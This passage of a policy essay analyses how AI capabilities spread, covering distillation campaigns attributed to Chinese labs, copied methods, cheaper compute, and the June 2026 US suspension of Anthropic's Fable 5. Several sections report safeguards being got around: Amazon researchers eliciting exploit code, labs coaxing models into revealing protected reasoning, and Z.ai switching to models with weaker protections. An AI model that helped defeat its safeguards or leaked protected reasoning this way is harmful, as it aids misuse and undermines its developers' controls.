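R1 is much bigger than the table suggests, because it uses only a small part of its 671 billion parameters for each token, yet the largest student came close to matching it. DeepSeek also trained a model of the same size as that student by reinforcement learning alone. That model scored 47 percent on AIME, while the distilled one scored 72.6 percent, so copying was both cheaper and better for a model that small. DeepSeek reasonably added that going beyond the existing level, rather than copying it, might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

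*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) offers an explanation. Models got many attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. By this measure, reinforcement learning mostly made a model more reliable at problems its base version could already solve occasionally. The 7-billion-parameter student distilled from R1 did consistently better than its base version, apparently because it had learned ways of reasoning that the base version lacked. One small student and one teacher are weak evidence for a general rule, but the result suggests why a follower might want both methods, using distillation to supply new approaches and reinforcement learning to make them reliable.

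Epoch AI finds that distillation cuts the computing power needed by several times on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH, a difference it considers suspicious. Broader evidence gives smaller figures. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers also used other techniques, so sixfold is an upper bound on the gain from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. Epoch weakly guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad ability by several times, and for one narrow skill by far more. It doubts that the saving for broad ability reaches ten times, which is about the gap between the richest American labs and many of their followers.

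Distilled models lose more capability the smaller they are, as the table shows, and often recall facts poorly. They may also look better on the benchmarks their developers had in mind than on other tasks. Interconnects reports many cases in which training on a strong teacher's outputs made the student model worse, for reasons nobody could predict.

The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that Kimi K3's weak hacking and mathematics, alongside its strong scores on popular benchmarks, could be a sign of distillation. The weak hacking could also be because closed labs train their public models to refuse dangerous security work, which leaves less of it to copy. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Z.ai trying to collect hacking skills from Fable before releasing GLM-5.3. Fable's safeguards spoiled the answers, so Z.ai's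 staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model, which they thought had weaker protections.

Anthropic also says, without giving measurements, that a student can acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities from exchanges that contain little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over. The student that recognised a digit it had never seen makes this believable, though that student learned from the teacher's full probabilities.

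### The accusations against Chinese labs

Anthropic does not sell access to its models in China. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese labs of copying its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its answer). It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts mostly came through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Anthropic caught MiniMax while the copying was still going on. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. None of the three labs had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

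Bigger numbers followed. Lawfare describes a letter in which Anthropic told American lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September Anthropic named seven labs and gave volumes for five of them. The periods differ, so the last column converts the totals into rough daily averages:

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
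|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's 14 days may have been unusually busy, but its traffic on an average July day was still more than five times the total Anthropic had attributed to it in February.

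An exchange with Claude doesn't necessarily produce a new training example. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as their own models' work, and saved at least some of the answers for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. The two labs missing from the table used other methods. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges.

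Several of these campaigns targeted hidden reasoning. Claude returns a coded reference to its reasoning, which the service can look up later in the conversation. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text. On 30 September, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that from early July operators had similarly manipulated its models into reproducing protected reasoning, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the company offered no hard evidence for this.

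By then the US government had made a stronger claim. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse six companies of distillation, call it the "critical core" of their development, and say the Chinese government probably knew about it. Parts of the advisory are careless. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but GPT-5 still came out after the period they give.

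China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026), and China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models (Martindale, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). After the June letter, Chen and Zhang (*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who attributed the accusation to anxiety about American technological dominance and said that the whole industry uses distillation. Alibaba had not answered their newspaper's request for comment. Anthropic added SenseTime to its list three months after the letter.

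Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures. The company says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, other companies' records. It also competes with the labs it accuses and advocates limits on their chips. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) provides separate evidence of the general practice. It draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and finds increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. It seems well established that the labs distill, but the estimates of how much depend on the accusers.

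### How much of the catch-up comes from distillation

The agencies infer distillation's importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much effort the companies made rather than how much they gained. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi says Moonshot would use distillation even if it helped only a little. He thinks it clearly contributed to Kimi K3 but accounts for nowhere near all of the model's capability.

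The dates support that. The agencies and the White House say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with the help of Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 about five weeks later, in mid-July. Data from Fable could have improved the last stages of training, but Moonshot can't have built a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from it in that time. Anthropic's own September report doesn't clearly support the accusation that Moonshot used Fable. It mentions only one distillation case involving Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, which appears to be Z.ai's, and in the episode it describes in most detail, Moonshot sent the great majority of its requests to Opus. In July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had also used OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm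 Distillation*.

People who build open models disagree about how much distillation matters, and Lambert's own statements differ. In mid-February, he wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) that constant distillation was probably behind a large portion of the open models' catching up, though it mattered less as reinforcement learning grew. Days later, in the Interconnects essay on Anthropic's accusations, he wouldn't call it a crucial factor in what Chinese labs achieve after the main stage of training. In MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, the engineer Florian Brand calls the worry overblown because distillation takes up only a small window of the training process. That reason is weak, since the training that brought DeepSeek's student models close to R1 was also short.

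The quantity of data is no longer the constraint on distillation. Interconnects estimates that the exchanges attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax in the February accusation came to 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's developers used about 20 billion at the comparable stage of training, and Epoch AI says that around 4 billion are enough to distill R1. A lab's ability to use the data matters more, and that depends on skilled researchers and chips.

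Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that ByteDance's founder barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. So at least one company seems to have thought that distillation speeds up progress. Comparing ByteDance's results with Moonshot's can't show by how much, because the two companies differ in too many other ways.

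Anthropic's new defences may provide a better test. In October the company said the defences had cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 percent, according to EconoTimes. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro soon afterwards and was only about two months behind the frontier, but it could have trained that model on exchanges it had collected earlier. If distillation is the core of these companies' development, models trained mostly on data from after the summer of 2026 should fall noticeably further behind, unless the companies switch to distilling another lab's models. Until such models appear, the most useful estimate is Epoch's guess that distillation reduces the compute developers need several-fold, though nobody has a good way of converting that into months behind the frontier.

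### Published methods and researchers who move

A developer can also reproduce a capability by copying the method behind it. This has happened quickly even when the leader published little. Epoch AI says a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Other developers also learn from a release that the capability is possible. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first one had.

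Chinese labs then published what OpenAI had kept to itself. DeepSeek's paper on R1 includes its reward rules, its training formula and settings such as the learning rate. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights with a technical report and software for running AI agents. It said the new design got 2.5 times as much out of each unit of compute. Lambert contrasts this deliberate sharing with Silicon Valley, where people discuss their employers' latest technical secrets with friends after work.

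Both kinds of sharing weaken exclusivity, but they give followers a limited advantage because the leaders read the same papers. MarketWatch reports that the American company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and that the American lab Thinking Machines used K2.5's outputs in training its own. Reproducing a method also takes time. Epoch points out that even a lab that understood a rival's new idea on the day of release might need three months for a new training run, and the rival would keep working during those months. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could get all the answers from other labs' work.

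Researchers who change jobs take unwritten knowledge with them, including which ideas failed. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as France's Mistral. But higher pay attracts researchers to the leading American labs. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and Epoch says that the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. At present, staff moves probably bring the leading labs at least as much knowledge as they take away. But these labs can't hire every capable researcher, and some of those working elsewhere will make the same discoveries independently. In a Carnegie Endowment sample of authors at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, 41 percent worked in China in 2025 and 34 percent in the United States, EconoTimes reports.

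### Cheaper training helps everyone, though not equally

Training a model of a given quality takes less money every year, because chips improve and researchers find better methods. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguished two consequences of this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Under the access effect, more developers can afford to reach a given level of capability. Under the performance effect, each developer can train a more capable model on the same budget. If the price of some capability falls from $100 million to $10 million, a company with $10 million can afford it for the first time. But a company with $100 million can now train a model that would previously have cost $1 billion, so the richest companies still reach new capabilities first.

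The access effect makes it harder for a government to keep a given capability scarce, however large its lead over other labs. But the performance effect helps a government build a better system than a rival's, as long as it keeps more compute than the rival and learns new methods as early as anyone else.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that much of this gain appears only at large scale. The largest single contribution came from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and its advantage over older designs grows with the amount of compute. Progress for small models has therefore been much slower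 than one halving every 8 months. This favours developers with many chips and makes the access effect weaker than it would be if every discovery helped all developers equally.

These rates are too slow to explain the measured lags. If compute requirements halve every 8 months, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 27 months to match the leader's present model through better methods alone, or about 17 at the fast end of the range. Yet by Epoch's rough estimates, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, using less than a tenth of the training compute. Six months of average progress would have cut the requirement by a factor of about 1.7, leaving a factor of about 6 unexplained. Distillation could account for much of that if Epoch's several-fold estimate is right, but so could copied methods, good engineering, training aimed at benchmarks,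 or waste in GPT-5's training. We can't tell from this calculation how much each contributed, but the followers' short lag seems to depend on something besides the general fall in compute requirements, and some of that may come from access to the leaders' models.

Running models is also getting cheaper. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a single high-end gaming card, costing under $2,500, were within a year of the frontier. Their practical lag may be longer, because they often learn from bigger models and their developers tend to tune them to benchmarks. The estimate also predates the jumps in capability of 2026. But anyone who has such a model can use it without an account, so a government that seized a lab could not cut off their access.

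### What a secret state project could stop

A defender of the nationalization forecast can reply that capabilities spread partly because developers allow it. Companies sell access to almost everything they build, and a state project wouldn't have to. If officials stopped selling access and publishing research, and kept researchers from leaving for competitors, rivals might take longer to catch up than they have under commercial competition.

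Distillation gives this reply its best support, because developers can't train on a model's answers if they can't obtain them. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it never opened to the general public. MiniMax switched to a new model within a day, which shows how quickly copiers take advantage of what the leaders release. But a project that closed only one lab's service would achieve little, since copiers could turn to a competitor, as Z.ai did when Fable's safeguards got in its way. The government would have to withdraw every American model near the frontier or put them all under the same restrictions.

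Some illustrative arithmetic shows what this might be worth. Suppose the followers are four months behind and currently move as fast as the leader. If distillation provides a share d of their pace and then stops, after t months they will trail by:

lag = 4 + d × t

The lag after a year is 6.4 months when d is a fifth and 10 months when d is a half. The effect is therefore worthwhile for a state that values a longer lead, but its size depends on d, which nobody knows. The formula also assumes that the leader keeps its old pace. If the takeover slows the leader by a larger fraction than the followers, the lead shrinks. With d at a fifth, a project that lost 30 percent of its speed would be less than three months ahead after a year.

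The other channels are harder to close. The leading labs have already stopped publishing most of their key methods, so a ban on publication would hold back less information than one might expect. Officials could restrict where staff worked next, but they couldn't take back what former employees had already told people, although that knowledge would go out of date. Secrecy would hide methods better than results. Once a government used a new capability in public, others would know it was possible, and knowing this was part of what set off the race to copy o1.

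The project could not take back what is already in circulation. Anyone can download R1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, calculate their full output probabilities and use them to train other models. DeepSeek's recipe for reinforcement learning is public. The Chinese labs would keep the millions of exchanges they have saved. Their researchers would also keep making discoveries, though they might stop publishing them if the Americans stopped publishing theirs. As long as they did publish, a secret project could read everyone else's work without sharing its own, an advantage that the objection tends to overlook.

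Secrecy would also be expensive. The labs pay for chips and researchers with money from customers and from investors who expect more customers, and a project that sold nothing would need public money instead. Interconnects argued that no leading lab was likely to stop selling access soon, because outside developers depend on it. Lambert counts user data among the leaders' advantages over open-model developers, and a closed project would lose most of it. The project would probably also lose some staff. Many researchers at American labs are foreign, and security rules that excluded them would push skilled people towards rival developers.

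A government could get part of the benefit of nationalization without owning a lab. Anthropic has reserved its Mythos models for selected customers, hidden more of Claude's reasoning and started asking users it finds suspicious to prove who they are. Anthropic says the new defences wrongly blocked fewer than 0.1 percent of requests, though some developers had to rewrite their software. If that holds up, officials could require similar measures of every American lab, which would harm research far less than a takeover. They would find it harder to control the trade in saved conversations. Martindale considers direct campaigns comparatively easy to stop and purchased transcripts harder to catch, because the original user may be a genuine customer who doesn't know that anyone is selling the conversation.

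## What happened when the US cut off one company's models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, and the company took them offline for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days, and existing models from other developers stayed available throughout. The episode is therefore a rough natural experiment in what a state gains by controlling a single lab. Officials got a leading model switched off within hours, but they could not withdraw the weaker models that could do much of the same work, and a strong new model came out that same week.

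### The order and its reversal

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to defensive security work by a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

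The events began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models. According to Axios, at least five other companies also contacted the administration.

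At 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, by Anthropic's account, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a government licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

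The order therefore cut off Americans as well as the foreigners it was aimed at. Even the National Security Agency (NSA), which had been testing Mythos, lost access, according to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique Amazon had found more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

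The government never published the order. Bloomberg obtained the letter and printed it on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, but he threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed, as News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports.

The legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, as it has often done with chips. But people who use Fable 5 over the internet receive its answers, not its weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had said in advisory opinions going back to 2009 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited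 concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet he applied it to foreigners from every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

The government did not have to buy Anthropic, pass a law or go to court first. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the letter had not required a review by other departments either, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. The order was a narrow form of soft nationalization, because the state decided who could use the product while the owners kept the company.

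On 26 June a second lab, OpenAI, limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without being ordered to. OpenAI said that this should not become the long-term default. Having several American labs near the frontier makes a full government takeover harder, but it seems to be a much smaller obstacle to government control over releases.

### What weaker models could already do

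Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on less capable models. It says many of them, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the demonstration code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

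The result for Kimi K2.7 matters most to the diffusion objection because Kimi K2.7 is an open-weight model. If Anthropic is right, the ability that prompted the order was already available to anyone who could run or rent that model. Seizing Anthropic, or even every lab in the United States, would not have changed that.

But Anthropic was a party to the dispute. It had recently raised money at a $965 billion valuation and was preparing to go public, so it badly wanted its best model back. It also chose which models to compare and did not say how often each one succeeded. A model that found the flaws once in fifty attempts would pass this test just like one that found them every time.

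Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, provides some outside support. She read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask. She called the government's response wildly disproportionate, according to The Decoder. Her opinion helps show how serious Amazon's discovery was, but she did not repeat the comparison between models.

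The comparison also covers only a narrow ability. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that Amazon's technique unlocked none of its special abilities. Open-weight models lacked those abilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, was far behind the earlier Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws. So Anthropic could be right that what Amazon found was commonplace, and officials could also be right that Fable 5's remaining safeguards blocked access to rare abilities.

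### The case for the government's caution

Officials seem to have been concerned about the rare ability. One told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models national security threats, because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This is close to Aschenbrenner's reasoning that a state guards a dangerous lead even when weaker systems are widespread.

Anthropic had given officials grounds for worry. It had argued for months that models of this class were too dangerous to release without safeguards, and it admitted that someone would probably find a general way around those safeguards eventually. When Amazon reported a partial failure two days after the launch, nobody in Washington could find out within an afternoon whether there were worse failures. Suspending a new model for a few days would do little harm compared with a serious attack on banks or power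 grids, and the government could reverse the suspension if it proved mistaken.

Officials had also lost some trust in Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. Some press accounts named the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for the suspicion. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

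The two sides disagree about how hard the government tried to avoid the order. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and officials described the controls as a last resort, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's side says that the 90-minute warning included no details of the threat. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company might well refuse to withdraw its main product over an unexplained danger.

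Caution is a better justification for the first few days of the suspension than for the rest. Kessler told Congress that the government had based the order on its own assessment of the risk, and he pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards in place before the order and those in place after it, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

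The government's terms for lifting the order are also hard to reconcile with a grave danger. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that the new filter recognises one known technique and leaves the model's abilities unchanged. If officials thought those abilities were too dangerous to release with imperfect safeguards, one more imperfect safeguard should not have satisfied them. But Anthropic also promised earlier government access to its new models, quick reports of serious safeguard failures and computing power for government research. The government may have valued the order more for securing these commitments than for keeping Fable 5 from foreigners.

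### GLM-5.2 as a replacement

Fable 5's users could go back to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. By the end of that weekend they also had Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Reports of its release date differ because Z.ai gave it to subscribers of its coding service on Saturday 13 June and published the weights on Tuesday 16 June (Willison 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* gives the same dates and suggests that Z.ai launched on a Saturday to take advantage of the mood against Anthropic. The order may have affected when Z.ai launched the model, but Z.ai must already have built it.

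GLM-5.2 was weaker than Fable 5 and far cheaper. Most of these figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*:

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, version 4.1 | 51 | 56 | 60 |
| Long office projects (Elo rating) | 1,266 | 1,356 | 1,587 |
| Average cost per office project | $2.40 | – | $31 |
| Price per million input tokens | $1.40 | $5 | $10 |
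| Price per million output tokens | $4.40 | $25 | $50 |

Elo ratings come from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. If the usual formula applies here, GLM-5.2 would produce better work than Fable 5 about one time in seven, and better work than Opus 4.8 more than one time in three. It was therefore a poor substitute for Fable 5, which was no longer available, but a reasonable one for Opus 4.8, which most of Anthropic's customers had been using a week earlier.

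The gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 was wider on very long tasks. They scored 74.4 and 75.1 on one hard programming test, but 13 and 26 on a harder one, SWE-Marathon, according to Zhao in *当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8“意义重大”*, an article on a Chinese financial news site.

The list prices also make GLM-5.2 look cheaper than it was in practice, because it used more tokens than GPT-5.5 to do a task. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an essay on a personal website, reports that GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens per task and GPT-5.5 used 16,000. GPT-5.5 cost $30 per million output tokens. If these are all output tokens, a typical task cost about 18 cents with GLM-5.2 and 48 cents with GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 therefore cost a little over a third as much per task, though its list price was about a seventh as much per token.

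Investors reacted at once. The Hong Kong-listed shares of Z.ai's parent company rose by as much as 48 percent on Monday 15 June and closed up 32.8 percent (Chang, *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*). A week later the company's value passed HK$1 trillion, or about $128 billion (Chang and Feng, *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion*).

We can't say how much of this rise came from the order. The new model came out at the same time, and Wall Street banks were raising their bets on Chinese AI developers, according to Quartz (2026). Li (2026), in *Z.ai's HK$1tn rally tests China AI boom*, also asks whether the price reflected heavy speculation in a stock with few shares available to trade. Customers' behavior is better evidence of substitution.

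### Usage before, during and after the order

The best public data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to many companies' models. Chinese models already led there before the order, so the order cannot have caused their lead. They handled 61 percent of all tokens in February, according to *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026). The four most-used models in the week before the suspension were all Chinese, according to *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026).

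It might have widened the lead, but the weekly figures in *Quantitative Analysis* don't suggest that it did. The table gives shares of OpenRouter's traffic in percent. The last row adds up Z.ai, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent:

| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| OpenAI and Google together | 13.9 | 11.6 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
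| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Five Chinese developers together | 66.8 | 67.6 | 67.2 | 65.8 |

The essay concludes that GLM took Anthropic's lost share, but many of GLM-5.2's users may instead have switched from other cheap Chinese models. The essay's numbers fit that explanation at least as well. Between the second week and the fourth, Anthropic lost 3.1 points, while the four Chinese developers other than Z.ai lost a combined 8.5. Market shares don't show which users moved where, so they can't settle the question.

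Anthropic's absolute traffic fell only about 5 percent, from 5.95 trillion tokens in the week of Fable 5's release to 5.63 trillion in the last full week of the suspension. That was still over a fifth more than in the week before the release, when it was around 4.6 trillion, although the marketplace as a whole grew faster. Presumably many customers went back to Opus 4.8.

The starting share of zero given for Z.ai must be wrong, because the essay's daily figures show the older GLM-5.1 handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2 percent of the total. Z.ai's share rose from about 2 percent to 7 in two weeks, which is still a large gain.

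In the daily figures, the jump in Z.ai's traffic follows the release of its new model much more closely than it follows the suspension of Fable 5. On Monday 15 June, the first working day without Fable 5, Z.ai's models handled 50 billion tokens, less than usual. Their traffic rose to 262 billion on Tuesday, when Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights, and to 600 billion on Wednesday, before settling at about 330 billion. Oddly, most of Tuesday's traffic went to GLM-5.1, perhaps because of automatic routing, but by Friday most of it had moved to GLM-5.2.

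DeepSeek's R1 showed in 2025 that a good, cheap model can gain users without any government withdrawing an American rival. In the two months after its release, Chinese models' share of the global market rose from 3 to 13 percent, according to RAND figures reported by Reuters and cited in *Quantitative Analysis*. The missing rival and the publicity probably helped GLM-5.2, but these data don't show how much.

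Chinese models remained popular after Fable 5's return, holding all of OpenRouter's top five places in mid-July (Fortune, 2026). The figures for American companies alone are harder to interpret. CNBC data reported by Quartz (2026) in early July showed that these companies had sent more than 30 percent of their tokens to Chinese models every week since 8 February, with a peak of 46 percent. Later that month, eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cited estimates of 60 to 63 percent. At least part of the difference probably comes from how people counted rather than from a sudden rise after the order, because one of the eWeek estimates covers the first week of July.

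GLM-5.2 also grew quickly on the hosting platform Vercel, where its daily traffic rose about 27-fold in its first full week and its number of customers about 80-fold, Quartz reports. Usage started near zero, which inflates these multiples, but Vercel said it had seen no faster adoption in 2026. Companies that explained such moves mostly cited price. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said the company had halved its AI spending by steering more employees towards Kimi and GLM models.

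Token counts exaggerate what Anthropic lost. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had about 12 percent of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending there. Customers were apparently still paying high prices for the work they cared about most. If the 12 percent is comparable with June's figures, Anthropic's share of tokens kept falling after Fable 5 returned, which suggests that cheap competitors hurt it more than the suspension did.

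### Whether foreign buyers will turn to Chinese models

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected the order to change decisions that OpenRouter's weekly traffic would not show. He told Gordon that the order was the first time a government had made a developer restrict a model by nationality. Until Washington explained how it would approve models, he said, companies and governments would explore alternatives from outside the United States, including France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere and "capable Chinese open-source models".

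The same argument appears in The Cairo Review, and it is sound but limited. A bank or ministry that builds its software around a model needs to know that the model will still be available next year. Z.ai used much the same argument as a sales pitch on the Monday after the order.

The first official reactions differed. Gordon reports that Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI, another American supplier, for help with cyber defence. Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wanted the European Union to explore bringing Anthropic to Europe, according to Politis. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research expected Chinese open models to gain, but also expected rich countries in the Middle East to try to build their own models.

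Eighteen days is too short to test Triolo's prediction, since governments and large companies take months to choose suppliers. Buyers may also treat one brief suspension as an outage. Repeated suspensions would give them a much stronger reason to leave, and OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 two weeks later made further suspensions seem more likely.

### What the order can tell us about a takeover

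The episode supports the diffusion objection on one point. The government's control over a leading lab let it take that lab's model off the market in an evening, but did not remove comparable lower-level abilities from models that others sold or had already published. Seizing Anthropic outright would not have removed them either.

The prediction that governments will leave the labs alone because AI capability is spreading did badly here. During the calls on 12 June, Anthropic told officials that other available models could do the same thing, but this did not persuade them. They acted because they thought Mythos was different, or that Anthropic was not taking them seriously, or both. A government that cuts off a company's models over one flaw in one model's safeguards may well do more when the danger looks greater, even if its advisers explain that competitors are close behind.

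The order was still far from a takeover. Anthropic kept its weights and continued to run its own research, although its foreign employees could not use Mythos 5 for two weeks. Nobody had to merge rival teams or persuade researchers to work for the state. The episode therefore gives no evidence on whether a state project would lose staff, slow down or keep its methods secret, and how long a seized lab would stay ahead depends largely on those factors.

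The controls also ended too soon to show followers catching up. Even the shortest recent estimates put open-weight models about two months behind at release, more than three times as long as the controls lasted. Z.ai had done the work on GLM-5.2 before the order, so the model would have been just as good if Fable 5 had stayed online.

A takeover would probably cause more switching than the June cutoff did. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies had built it into their systems, and analysts at Forrester judged the direct losses limited for that reason, according to *Quantitative Analysis*. Customers could also fall back on Anthropic's older models, such as Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout. If a government closed a lab's entire service, customers who had relied on it for years would have to move everything to another supplier.

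## Whether controlling compute would work better than seizing labs

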